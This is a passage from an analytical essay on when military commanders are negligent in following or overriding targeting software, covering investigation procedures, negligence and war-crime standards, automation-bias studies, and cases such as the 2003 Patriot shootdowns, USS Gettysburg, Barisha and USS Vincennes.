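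The officer who reviews the report does not have to accept its findings or recommendations. Possible results include a reprimand, a poor evaluation and relief from command. The regulation generally gives a soldier notice and at least ten days to reply before final action. The effects can last for years. In a case before the U.S. Court of Federal Claims (2022), a board of inquiry questioned the findings of a 15-6 investigation and kept an Army major in service, but the Army still relied on the adverse report when it set his retirement grade. The court upheld the Army's decision because such boards had no power to clear an officer of misconduct that a 15-6 investigation had established.

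The Navy and Marine Corps use the same standard of proof. For a major incident, such as one that causes multiple deaths and suggests a serious lapse in judgment, they can convene a court of inquiry, which despite its name is a board of investigation (U.S. Navy, *JAGINST 5830.1A*, 2005). People under investigation can have a lawyer and cross-examine witnesses, which makes the process slower but fairer to them.

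In June 2025, the Army revised its regulation to require a "credibility assessment" before any fact-finding. Task & Purpose's *Army will look for false accusations, consider ‘credibility’ in misconduct cases* (2025) reports that officers now first look for information that is attributable or corroborated. The change followed a Defense Secretary's memo about equal-opportunity complaints, but Global Military Justice Reform's *New changes to U.S. Army reg on investigations* (2025) reports that the Army applied it to all administrative investigations. Rachel VanLandingham, a former Air Force lawyer, told Task & Purpose that the wording could shut out anonymous reports. A report of a bombed clinic should pass easily, because rubble and imagery corroborate it. An analyst's unsigned note that his unit approves targets without opening the images might fail, even though it could help prevent another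 such strike.

### Criminal investigations and civil suits

Military criminal investigators, such as the Naval Criminal Investigative Service, collect evidence of an offence for the lawyers and commanders who decide on charges. A conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, suspects may stay silent, and the outcome can be anything from no charge to imprisonment. In negligence cases, criminal and administrative inquiries are hard to separate. The U.S. Army's *Army Directive 2025-07 (Standardization of Investigation and Personnel Action Processes)* (2025) distinguishes a criminal suspect from the subject of an investigation, who may only have failed in a duty. But the military code makes some failures of duty a crime, so the clinic commander could be both.

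Victims or their relatives start a civil suit themselves, so commanders don't decide whether one takes place. Claimants normally have to show that their claim is more likely than not to be true, although a state can lose because it cannot explain its own decision, as in the Chora case. Witnesses may have to testify under oath, and a successful claimant usually receives money. The Naval Justice School warns that lawyers on both sides will ask for the command investigation first. If the Navy expects a claim, it must instead convene a litigation-report investigation and consult a military lawyer about it. An investigator writing about the clinic should therefore assume that a judge may read the report.

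### How much fault each consequence requires

The degree of fault is separate from the standard of proof. An investigator can be certain about what the commander did and still conclude that her conduct was not serious enough for a particular consequence. The table applies each threshold to her case, assuming that she sincerely believed the building was a command post and could have opened the second image in seconds.

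| Consequence | Degree of fault | The clinic commander |
|---|---|---|
| State responsibility | A breach of the law of war by the state's forces. No individual need be guilty. | Likely, because a feasible check would have revealed the clinic |
| War crime of attacking civilians or civilian objects (Rome Statute) | Intent and knowledge | No |
| Command responsibility (Rome Statute, Article 28) | The commander knew or should have known of crimes by forces under their control, and failed to act | No, unless a subordinate committed a crime |
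| Dereliction of duty through neglect (US military code, Article 92) | Ordinary negligence in a duty the person knew of or should have known of | Likely |
| Negligent homicide (US military code, Article 134) | Ordinary negligence that causes an unlawful death | Possible, but prosecutors must prove that the killing was unlawful |
| Reprimand or relief from command | No single threshold. A superior's loss of confidence may be enough for relief. | Likely |
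| Damages | Usually negligence, where a court will hear the claim | Depends largely on whether the state is immune from suit |

The inquiry in the first row does not require anyone to be guilty, because the duty belongs to the state. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the Minab strike, treats the duty to attack only military targets as objective, so a sincere mistake does not make an attack on a school lawful. It adds that the United States accepts a reasonable, good-faith belief. Failure to verify the target is a separate breach. On either view, the clinic strike would probably be unlawful, because the commander's belief was unreasonable.

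Two rows depend on ordinary negligence, but negligent homicide is much harder to prosecute after a strike. Killing in a lawful attack is not a crime, so a prosecutor has to show both that the attack lost that protection and that the commander was careless. Involuntary manslaughter requires more than ordinary carelessness, usually what military law calls culpable negligence, a disregard for the foreseeable consequences to other people.

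The armed forces have often preferred administrative action. In October 2015 a US gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in the Afghan city of Kunduz and killed 42 people, after its crew mistook the hospital for a building that the Taliban had seized. US Central Command disciplined 16 service members, including a general, with measures such as reprimands and removal from command, but nobody faced a court-martial. The head of the command said the term "war crimes" was typically for intentional acts.

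### Dereliction through neglect

Article 92 is the most realistic criminal charge for the clinic commander. The US Manual for Courts-Martial requires proof that the accused had certain duties, knew or reasonably should have known of them, and was derelict in performing them. Dereliction can be wilful, or it can result from neglect or from inefficiency without a just excuse. Under the Manual, an act or omission is negligent if a person with a duty of due care shows a "lack of that degree of care which a reasonably prudent person would have exercised" in similar circumstances.

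Under this definition, the software's advice is one of the circumstances, so a prudent officer may give it some weight. But an officer cannot pass her duty of care to the program by accepting its output. The prosecutor does not have to show that she understood the code or suspected that the building was a clinic, only that a prudent officer with her training and the same four minutes would have opened the image.

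The prosecutor must also identify a specific duty, such as a unit rule that the approving officer must view all attached imagery. An allegation that "she relied too much on AI" is not specific enough. Without such a rule, a prosecutor could point to the rules of engagement or the standing procedures for verifying targets. International policy is too general to support a charge but may help show what prudence requires. A non-binding declaration on military AI, launched by the United States in 2023, calls on personnel to "exercise appropriate care". West (2024), in *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*, interprets the phrase as requiring conscious decisions that take account of what the system does, the person's training on it, and their knowledge of the target and its surroundings.

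The basic offence of dereliction does not require a death. If a clear duty required the commander to open the images, each approval without looking could be dereliction, even when the target was genuine. The maximum confinement for dereliction through neglect is three months, but it rises to 18 months if the neglect resulted in death or grievous bodily harm.

The Manual also excludes ineptitude from dereliction. A recruit who tries hard in rifle training but still cannot shoot well enough is not derelict. An operator who followed every instruction but was never trained in what a score of 91 meant has a similar defence, and the investigator should then examine whoever assigned him without that training. That person may be beyond the reach of Article 92, which, according to Just Security, applies only to uniformed personnel. Just Security also notes that liability depends on tying the failure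 to a specific individual, which may be the hardest thing to prove when a decision passed through many analysts and databases.

### The gap between negligence and war crimes

The Rome Statute normally requires intent and knowledge, and the relevant offence is "intentionally directing" an attack at civilians or civilian objects. Just Security concludes that even gross negligence would not be enough, and that an error caused by out-of-date records falls well short of a war crime.

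Recklessness is a harder case, as when the commander approves the strike despite the liaison officer's warning. In the Galić case, the Yugoslavia tribunal's trial judges held that a "wilful" attack on civilians could include a reckless one, though not a merely negligent one. The International Criminal Court's appeal judges have set a higher bar, interpreting the Rome Statute's general rule as requiring a person to be virtually certain that the consequence will follow. A commander who thought there was a one in five chance of hitting a clinic might have been guilty under the tribunal's standard but not under the International Criminal Court's.

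Command responsibility under Article 28 does not solve this problem if the operator also honestly believed the screen. The article covers a commander's failure to prevent or punish crimes by forces under their control, and in that case the operator committed no war crime. The article's "should have known" standard for military commanders doesn't change this. Just Security gives a stricter test, that the commander "consciously disregarded" clear information, but the statute applies that wording to civilian superiors.

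Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, propose closing the gap by adapting existing law to treat decision-support software as a "digital subordinate". Commanders have to train their subordinates, intervene to prevent violations and discipline offenders. For software, training would mean testing the system and correcting its errors, intervention would mean being able to override or stop it, and discipline would fall on the people responsible for it. Negligence would be enough to convict a commander, and "commander" would also cover developers and procurement officers who control part of the system.

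The problem with this proposal is that software cannot commit a crime. Scharf and Bazzy accept that AI lacks agency and intent, so a court would have to find that a crime occurred even though no one committed it before it could blame the commander for failing to prevent it. Article 22 of the Rome Statute forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy. A legislature could create a new offence of negligently supervising a targeting system, which would be a more honest way to reach the same result.

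Scharf and Bazzy also draw on the International Criminal Court's 2014 conviction of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, as an accessory to an attack on the village of Bogoro. He was convicted because he had knowingly contributed to the attack, including by providing weapons. By analogy, someone who knowingly relied on a system with known or foreseeable risks could be an accessory to a "digital co-perpetrator". Scharf and Bazzy prefer this approach to strict liability, which would require no fault, because international criminal law has traditionally required a guilty state of mind for serious crimes. They also argue that their approach would stop people from protecting themselves by staying ignorant of how a system works.

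The comparison fails because Katanga knowingly helped people who meant to commit crimes. If everyone in the targeting cell believed what the screen showed, the commander had no such group to help. The proposal is more persuasive for an official who keeps a system in use after learning that it marks clinics as command posts. Even then, the official has knowingly taken a risk, which the International Criminal Court's judges have so far treated as insufficient. Article 92 already covers people who were ignorant of duties they should have known, so there is no need to call them war criminals.

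Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, notes that nobody has yet prosecuted a war crime committed with an AI-enabled targeting system. War crimes in the conduct of hostilities now require direct intent, but she expects the mental element to shift towards knowledge and risk, so that cases would depend on whether a person could foresee and understand the danger to civilians. She also expects more cases about omissions, because people who supervise machines cause harm mainly by failing to step in.

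Bo's forecast may prove right, but investigators cannot apply it as law today, and it would require the International Criminal Court to move away from its own rulings. Foreseeability is also difficult to judge when a system is opaque, and Bo acknowledges that causation may be impossible to test with some AI methods. A lower threshold could also lead courts to blame the wrong person. She cites research on aviation accidents in which people kept blaming the pilot after control had shifted to automated systems, and she worries that courts will blame operators in the same way. A prosecutor with a risk-based offence would identify the commander who approved the clinic strike much sooner than the official who accepted the software's error rate.

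Others accept that negligence is not a war crime. The law professor Kevin Jon Heller, to whom Bo was replying, regards a soldier's honest mistake about a target as a non-criminal accident and thinks autonomous weapons create a special problem only if they widen the existing gap. West argues that command responsibility and state responsibility are already sufficient, and that armed forces should focus on predictable systems, training and discipline. A good reason to keep the threshold high is that the public should be able to conclude from a war crime conviction that someone deliberately attacked people the law protects. They could conclude much less if convictions also covered officers who failed to open an image.

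Bo attributes the present gap to choices, including the choice to criminalise mainly intended harm and the lack of political will to pursue the rest. She thinks the word "mistake" can hide failures of a whole system, since each person in a strike can blame someone else's estimate or intelligence. West's position also relies too heavily on command responsibility, which does not cover a strike in which everyone was honestly wrong. Careless individuals will then face only Article 92 charges or administrative action, both of which depend on the armed force that carried out the strike. After the Kunduz hospital attack, Central Command kept the names of the 16 people it had disciplined private, and Médecins Sans Frontières called the punishments out of proportion to the harm.

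## When following a flawed recommendation is negligent

Following wrong advice is not negligent in itself, so an investigator has to identify something the clinic commander did wrong in relying on it. The investigator needs to find out whether anyone had tested the system for this kind of target, what she knew about its error rate, and whether anything contradicted the output. It also matters whether she had time for an independent check and whether any check she made was in fact independent. The less time a commander has for checking, the better the system's record must be before she can reasonably rely on it.

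### How much a flag proves

Suppose that a system flags 90% of the military buildings it examines and wrongly flags 10% of the civilian ones. The likelihood that a flagged building is military also depends on what share of the examined buildings are military, so it is not always 90%. If the system examines 10,000 buildings around an army base and half of them are military, it flags 4,500 of the 5,000 military buildings and 500 of the 5,000 civilian ones, so 90% of its flags are right.

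Now suppose a unit uses the same system in a city district where only 5% of the buildings are military. It flags 450 of the 500 military buildings and 950 of the 9,500 civilian ones, so only 450 of its 1,400 flags are correct, or about 32%. The system's error rates are no higher than before, but there are many more civilian buildings for it to flag by mistake.

The table shows the results of a second check of those 1,400 flagged buildings, using a method with the same error rates. The last row assumes that old records caused the wrong flags, so a check that uses the same records repeats the errors.

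| What the commander has | Military buildings | Civilian buildings | Chance that a building is military |
|---|---|---|---|
| The flag alone | 450 | 950 | 32% |
| The flag and an independent check that agrees | 405 | 95 | 81% |
| The flag and an independent check that disagrees | 45 | 855 | 5% |
| The flag and a check of the same stale database | 450 | 950 | 32% |

The calculation is quicker with odds. The system is nine times as likely to flag a military building as a civilian one, so each independent flag multiplies the odds that a building is military by nine. In the city district, those odds start at 1 to 19, then rise to 9 to 19 after one flag and 81 to 19 after two, a probability of 81%. A third independent check that agreed would raise the probability to about 97%. A check that disagrees cancels one that agrees, so the probability in the third row returns to 5%.

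The treaties give no percentage for how certain a commander must be that a target is military before attacking it. But a flag that is right 32% of the time can hardly overcome the US manual's presumption that a building is protected, because the building is about twice as likely to be civilian as military. At 81%, almost one strike in five would still hit a civilian building, so a commander with time for a third check should make it.

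The investigator should therefore ask what the clinic commander's score of 91 measured. If engineers calculated it from a test set in which half the buildings were military, the same score could be much weaker evidence that a building in a residential district is military. Nobody can expect her to work that out in four minutes. Her staff could have counted in advance how many earlier flags in the district were right and shown her that number next to the score. If they had the records and never counted, the investigator should ask them why.

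### Whether the second check was independent

An out-of-date record, the kind of error at issue in the Minab school strike, could mislead both the software that nominates a building and the officer who looks it up afterwards, if both rely on the same source. A no-strike list, which names places that forces must not attack, is a good safeguard only if its entries come from a different source than the software's data. A shared source also affects causation. If a clinic was missing from the database behind both the nomination and the no-strike list, the commander may have been careless not to consult the list, but consulting it would not have prevented the harm.

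Checks can also be partly independent. When the commander opens the image attached to the target entry, she is looking at a picture that the software may already have scored. She can notice a red crescent that the software was not trained to recognise, but not anything that changed after the picture was taken. A phone call to a liaison officer who knows the district is a better check because he may have seen the building himself. If he had only read about it on the same system, his confirmation would add nothing.

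The law already expects some of this. In the Lieber Institute's *Fighting at Machine Speed* (2026), Captain Megan Ezekannagha, a US artillery officer, lists the precautions in the US manual, which include reviewing the reliability of the information behind a target, checking the target against no-strike lists, and gathering more information, for instance by visual identification. Officers are also supposed to review already approved targets in case the enemy has stopped using them. She recommends that units verify the databases behind their software on a schedule and name people responsible for keeping them current. She writes that a unit that neglects this risks systematic breaches of the law even when individual commanders act in good faith.

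Ezekannagha also thinks that good faith requires commanders to learn how their systems work and fit them into their procedures. That seems right, but commanders would have to do this mainly in training, not on the night of the strike. A commander cannot test software herself. If an official evaluation covered this sort of building and district and showed a low error rate, she could reasonably rely on it, and the evaluators would be responsible for any error in it. If she knew that nobody had tested the system on clinics or residential streets, she needed other evidence before she approved the strike. The case is hardest when nobody told the commander anything about the system's testing. She should at least have asked, and an investigator should find out whether other officers did.

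Ezekannagha contrasts planned targeting, where commanders have more time and the law expects more of them, with fire against artillery that is shelling their own troops. The clinic commander had four minutes, which puts her between the two.

### Experiments on automation bias

*What is Human in Judgment?* provides the best military evidence on how often trained people accept wrong advice from a machine. It reports a survey experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. The cadets had either seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice described as coming from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public in nine countries, also aged 25 or under and with some university education, who had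 done the same task in 2022.

In the easier trials, where a careful person could see the right answer, the cadets switched to wrong advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Those percentages include trials where the advice was right. For wrong AI advice alone, after adjusting for differences between the groups, the estimates were about 8% and 18%. Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials.

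Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the researchers said the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they said testing was still under way. The public barely reacted to the difference. The cadets' response was sensible, but it made them rely on whoever described the adviser. In this study, the researchers had assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the adviser described as well tested was no more accurate than the other.

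These results are encouraging, but the cadets were students and no lives depended on their answers. The cadets also differed from the public in many ways besides military training, so the experiment cannot show that training made the difference. The order also matters, since cadets answered before they saw the advice, while the clinic commander saw the score of 91 before anything else.

Medical studies test qualified professionals, but the findings vary widely. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, which ran from June to August 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors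 in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors averaged 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, and named the right top diagnosis in 76.1% of cases, against 90.5%.

The doctors could choose whether to use the software, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Only half of the cases contained errors, so the loss on those cases was probably about twice the average. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether training reduced the problem, only that 20 hours of training did not remove it.

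A wrong answer is much harder to resist when evidence appears to support it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors working in dermatology each answered 16 questions alone. They then saw an AI system's answer with citations, judged whether the citations supported it, and could change their own answer. The system raised overall accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. It led doctors to correct 110 wrong answers and to abandon 23 right ones.

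In 48 of the decisions, the doctor had been right and the system was wrong. When the doctors thought that none of the citations supported the system's answer, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 decisions. When they thought that at least one did, they kept their own in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and some doctors may have judged a citation supportive because the answer had already persuaded them. Either way, the doctors were checking the system's answer against sources it had chosen.

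The same pattern would weaken a human check on the flagged buildings in the city district. Suppose that an analyst approves all 450 correct flags but resists wrong ones only as often as the doctors did when the citations looked supportive, about 35% of the time. He would approve 619 of the 950 civilian buildings, and his review would raise the share of military buildings only from 32% of those flagged to 42% of those approved. If he resisted as often as the doctors did without apparent support, 92% of the time, about 86% of the approved buildings would be military. Nobody has measured targeting analysts this way, so these percentages are only illustrations, but they show why an investigator should ask what information the analyst saw before he agreed and whether the software had selected it.

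Experience makes people less likely to follow wrong AI advice, but it does not protect everyone. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists were right about 82% of the time with correct suggestions and 45.5% with wrong ones. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to 19.8%. Real products may be wrong much less often, but that does not necessarily make people more alert. According to earlier research cited in *What is Human in Judgment?*, people make more of these errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A system's good record therefore makes it more reasonable to rely on its advice,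 but also makes people less likely to check that advice carefully.

Warnings have also had limited effect. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, describes research in which clinicians followed wrong advice on chest X-rays even after learning that the system was unreliable. Commanders may likewise adjust too little for a system's known error rate, so an armed force needs to do more than publish it.

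Other studies found much less harm. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 radiography experiment, wrong AI feedback reduced accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 points among students, while correct feedback raised it by 13.4 points. In a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the software was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and pathologists adopted its error and lost accuracy in 12 of those. Pathologists normally work from the tissue itself, which may explain why they caught so many errors. A commander who sees only a score and a short summary is in a weaker position to catch them.

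One could argue from this research that automation bias is normal and so cannot be negligent. If many qualified doctors abandon a correct answer when a machine disagrees, an investigator cannot easily claim that no reasonable commander would have done the same. One could reply that the law sets a standard of care instead of measuring average behaviour, and that a known weakness calls for more care. Under the United States' 2023 declaration on military AI, states should train personnel to reduce the risk of automation bias, so a trained officer should know about it.

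Both arguments have some force, and which one applies will usually depend on the facts. Most of the people in these experiments looked at the evidence and then gave the machine too much weight. If the clinic commander had opened the second image, seen a faint mark on the roof and decided that the software was more likely to be right, she would have made a mistake that trained people often make. I would be reluctant to call that negligent without some further fact, such as a recent warning about clinics. But she approved the strike without opening the image. The experiments help explain why she felt no need to open it, but they do not show that a reasonable officer would skip a check that took seconds. They also make her superiors' position worse, because anyone who designs an approval process can now foresee that people will accept some wrong advice.

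### Two Patriot shootdowns and a finding of no negligence

The US Army's Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two allied aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Patriot of that time did not use machine learning, and classified radar tracks as missiles using fixed criteria that programmers had written. A psychologist who began working with Patriot in the late 1970s recalled for CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, that the human side of automation is often the hardest to get right.

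The better-documented case involves a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry. As the Tornado began its descent, its flight path matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Patriot crew saw a symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. Their equipment sent the coded query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, killing the Tornado's two airmen.

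The missing reply was not independent evidence that the track was hostile, because the computer had already counted it as one reason for that classification. The Tornado's transponder had probably lost power without showing a fault in the cockpit, so it could not answer the encrypted query. The battery could not use the simpler, unencrypted query because nobody had loaded the codes for it. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. They could not see the wider air picture, which might have shown them a friendly aircraft returning home.

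Others had made most of the relevant decisions before that night. The board thought the classification criteria were far too broad, because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world instead of only those Iraq was known to have. The army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, without focusing on false alarms. According to FlightGlobal, the operators were newly trained and were monitoring up to 50 tracks. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed, but a crew that believes a missile is heading for it has a strong reason not to wait.

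*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that US Central Command found no negligence by the crew and did not charge or discipline anyone. That was fair to the crew, who had no contrary information, no second source and almost no time, and who did what they had been trained to do. But others may still have been careless, and an investigator should also have asked who approved such broad criteria for this war and who sent a battery into it without its radios.

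Eleven days after the Tornado was lost, the Patriot system classified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and a Patriot missile killed its pilot. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed both shootdowns and Patriot's overall performance. In 30 days, Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The board put the ratio of friendly to enemy flights at 4,000 to 1.

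The war thus provided a real example of the city-district calculation. Two aircraft were wrongly engaged in 41,000 sorties, an error rate of about one in 20,000. But there were only nine genuine missiles, so the two mistakes made up 18% of the 11 engagements. The board described the operating protocol as largely automatic, which suited heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to skies with many friendly aircraft. It recommended giving operators more control.

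### The USS Gettysburg and neglected warning signs

Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at US Navy fighter jets that were landing on the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The strike group had just bombed Houthi targets in Yemen, and the Houthis were firing drones and cruise missiles back. The Gettysburg's crew mistook the jets for cruise missiles. The first missile destroyed an F/A-18, whose two crew members ejected in time. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind another jet.

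The Gettysburg's Aegis combat system was also older automation, not the kind of AI that now nominates targets. It combines radar tracks, identification signals and data from other ships and aircraft, and several of these sources were failing. Link 16, the network that shares positions among friendly forces, had been unreliable for weeks and was down for about three hours that evening. The ship's system for identifying friendly aircraft failed repeatedly, and the people on watch did not know. A helicopter landing had forced the ship to reduce its radar coverage until shortly before the engagement, and the radar plane overhead also had problems.

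Seck reports in *Five minutes of chaos* that the ship's crew had tagged the two jets as "unknown" and believed all friendly aircraft had already landed. Investigators blamed an "expectation and false belief" that the identification system and data link were working. After a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us", nearly five minutes passed without an order to cease fire.

The Navy released the investigation in December 2025. Investigators concluded that, given all the information available to the captain, his decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent", as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps*. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the crew should have recognized from "multiple data points" that the aircraft were friendly. Investigators also found that people throughout the chain of command had relied too much on the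 accuracy of the ship's technology and had failed to notice warning signs or voice concerns.

The captain was unreasonable and the Patriot crew was not because he had far more opportunity to learn that his equipment was unreliable. Both thought that a missile was coming and had little time. According to The War Zone, the investigators counted the ship's faulty systems and poorly prepared watch teams against the captain because he had been able to understand and mitigate both. His crew had seen the faults for weeks, whereas the Patriot crew had no reason to suspect that the Tornado's transponder was dead. On this reasoning, most of the captain's negligence came before the night of the shooting, because he could have found out about the faults by then and made sure that the watch knew. He could also have checked with the carrier, which knew that it was landing jets and did not depend on his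 ship's identification system.

The captain has a partial defence. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group and had not taken part in planning that day's attack. He told investigators he was surprised when commanders reassigned strike jets to air defence, and he had called his superiors to voice concern. The Navy later found that the identification fault affected other ships too, and it has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies. The fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, admitted failing to assess the total risk that had built up in the strike group. The Navy's public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), does not mention the faulty systems. It attributes the shootdown to too little joint training, poor cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup" on the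 cruiser, meaning crew members did not challenge a mistake.

"Neither reasonable nor prudent" is close to the legal definition of negligence, but it is a finding by command investigators, not a conviction. The captain left the ship in January 2025. The Washington Times describes this as the end of a standard two-year tour, and the Navy has kept its disciplinary measures secret. Under a test of care, investigators were right to judge the captain much more severely than the Patriot crew, even though nobody died in the captain's case and the Patriot crew's missile killed two people.

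### Barisha: a correct detection and an unanswered question

In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, two friends were driving Barakat, a 35-year-old farm labourer, home from an olive press. Most US surveillance was pointed at the compound. According to Shabibi, Project Maven's software detected a vehicle that US personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters killed the two friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand.

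Unlike Patriot and Aegis, Maven used AI in the modern sense, with computer-vision models trained on large amounts of drone footage to recognise people and vehicles. The early models were unreliable. A Lawfare review of Katrina Manson's book on Maven describes detections that were wrong more than half the time, and special operators who disconnected the software because they found it useless. In another live raid, however, an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed. The models later improved, so the early error rate cannot be applied to Barisha.

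Maven correctly detected a vehicle at Barisha, but it had not established who was inside or whether they were a threat. An investigator who asked only whether Maven had worked would find no fault with it, and could miss the most important question, which is why the commander believed the vehicle was hostile. Testing whether a system can find vehicles does not test whether it can tell fighters from farm workers. An attack near a raid on a heavily defended compound may have left very little time, but the aircraft could perhaps have taken a closer look after Maven detected the vehicle. The public accounts do not reveal whether anyone did, so they are not enough to find the commander negligent or to clear him.

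The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. It opened a second review after an investigation by NPR, the US public radio network, but never released the results. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) adds that Maven's part in the attack became public only this year, in Manson's book, so Barakat could not have asked about the software when he made his claim. Other claimants may not know to ask either, because the number of US strikes that Maven has assisted is still classified.

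## When overriding a recommendation or warning is negligent

A commander can override the software by refusing to attack a building it recommended as a target, or by attacking one it marked as protected. Refusing a strike may let the enemy escape or leave her own troops exposed, and dismissing a warning may kill civilians. An investigator should expect different justifications for each, because the law of war requires attackers to resolve doubt in favour of civilians.

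### Refusing a strike and dismissing a warning

Under Article 50 of Additional Protocol I, an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Article 52 has a similar rule for buildings normally used for civilian purposes, such as homes and schools. Article 57 requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military.

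Suppose the clinic commander's software recommends the strike and she refuses because she finds one image of vehicles and an aerial unconvincing. Even if the building was a command post, she has not broken the law of war, which permits attacks on military targets but does not require them. Any duty to attack comes from her orders and her responsibility for her own troops. An investigator could call the refusal negligent only if she ignored good evidence of a threat she was supposed to deal with, or refused without looking at the evidence.

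Now suppose the software marks the building as a possible clinic and she attacks anyway. She needs a reason to think the warning is wrong about this building, beyond a general distrust of software. An example is footage from that morning of a rocket crew working inside what an old record lists as a clinic.

How much weight she should give the warning depends on how often the system gives false alarms. Suppose her other evidence makes her 80% sure that the building is military (odds of 4 to 1). If the system warns about 90% of civilian buildings and 10% of military ones, a warning changes the odds to 4 to 9, and the probability that the building is military falls to 31%. If it warns about 50% of military buildings instead of 10%, the probability falls only to 69%. In either case she should look again before attacking. But staff who see many false alarms learn to dismiss warnings unread, as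 hospital doctors often do with automated drug alerts, so an investigator should also ask who tolerated the false alarms. A similar question arises about the Minab strike, where warnings did not stop the attack.

The presumption of civilian status is harder to accept for a commander whose own people may die if she waits. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly fired two missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 sailors. The ship had not fired back, and US commanders in the Gulf then received revised rules stressing that they did not have to wait for an attacker to shoot first. Under Britain's 1998 declaration on Additional Protocol I, the presumption that a person is a civilian applies only if substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the information, and it does not override the duty to protect troops.

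This argument is strong when a missile may arrive within a minute, but much weaker when a commander is planning an attack on a building and is not under fire. The clinic commander risked losing a target, which matters militarily, but she was not in immediate danger.

### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian fighters also used. Seven minutes later the ship shot the airliner down, killing all 290 people on board. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry and the endorsements of the senior officers who reviewed it. Like the Gettysburg, the Vincennes used the Aegis combat system, which was not AI. Aegis displayed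 each aircraft's height, speed and identification signals, but the crew had to decide what the aircraft was.

The mistake began when the operator who checked identification signals left his equipment set to read replies from the area around Bandar Abbas as the airliner flew towards the ship. He saw a military code associated with Iranian F-14s, which probably came from an aircraft on the ground, and reported a possible F-14. Aegis recorded only a code that civilian flights use, although a military aircraft could send it too. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, a sailor checked the published flight schedule and missed the airliner, partly because the room was dark, the flight was late and its destination was in another time zone. One officer saw the aircraft climbing and called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial flight. The captain, Will Rogers,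 raised his hand to acknowledge him.

The crew reported the aircraft's height correctly until it was about 15 nautical miles away. Then one operator began calling out that it was descending, and others came to believe it. Aegis showed it climbing steadily, and the missiles hit it at about 13,500 feet. The large screens in front of Rogers could not show height, so he relied on an officer who advised him on air defence. That officer had the correct height on a console in front of him but did not check it. He told investigators that data "doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. Rogers had known of the aircraft for less than four minutes.

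*What is Human in Judgment?* says that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner in this case and the crew rejected its output, but the official record does not support that. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement that nobody had advertised Aegis as able to identify aircraft types. The crew acted on a belief that the system's readings contradicted, but most of them never compared the belief with the readings. An officer who sees that an aircraft is climbing and fires anyway has knowingly taken a risk, whereas one who never checks may only have been careless.

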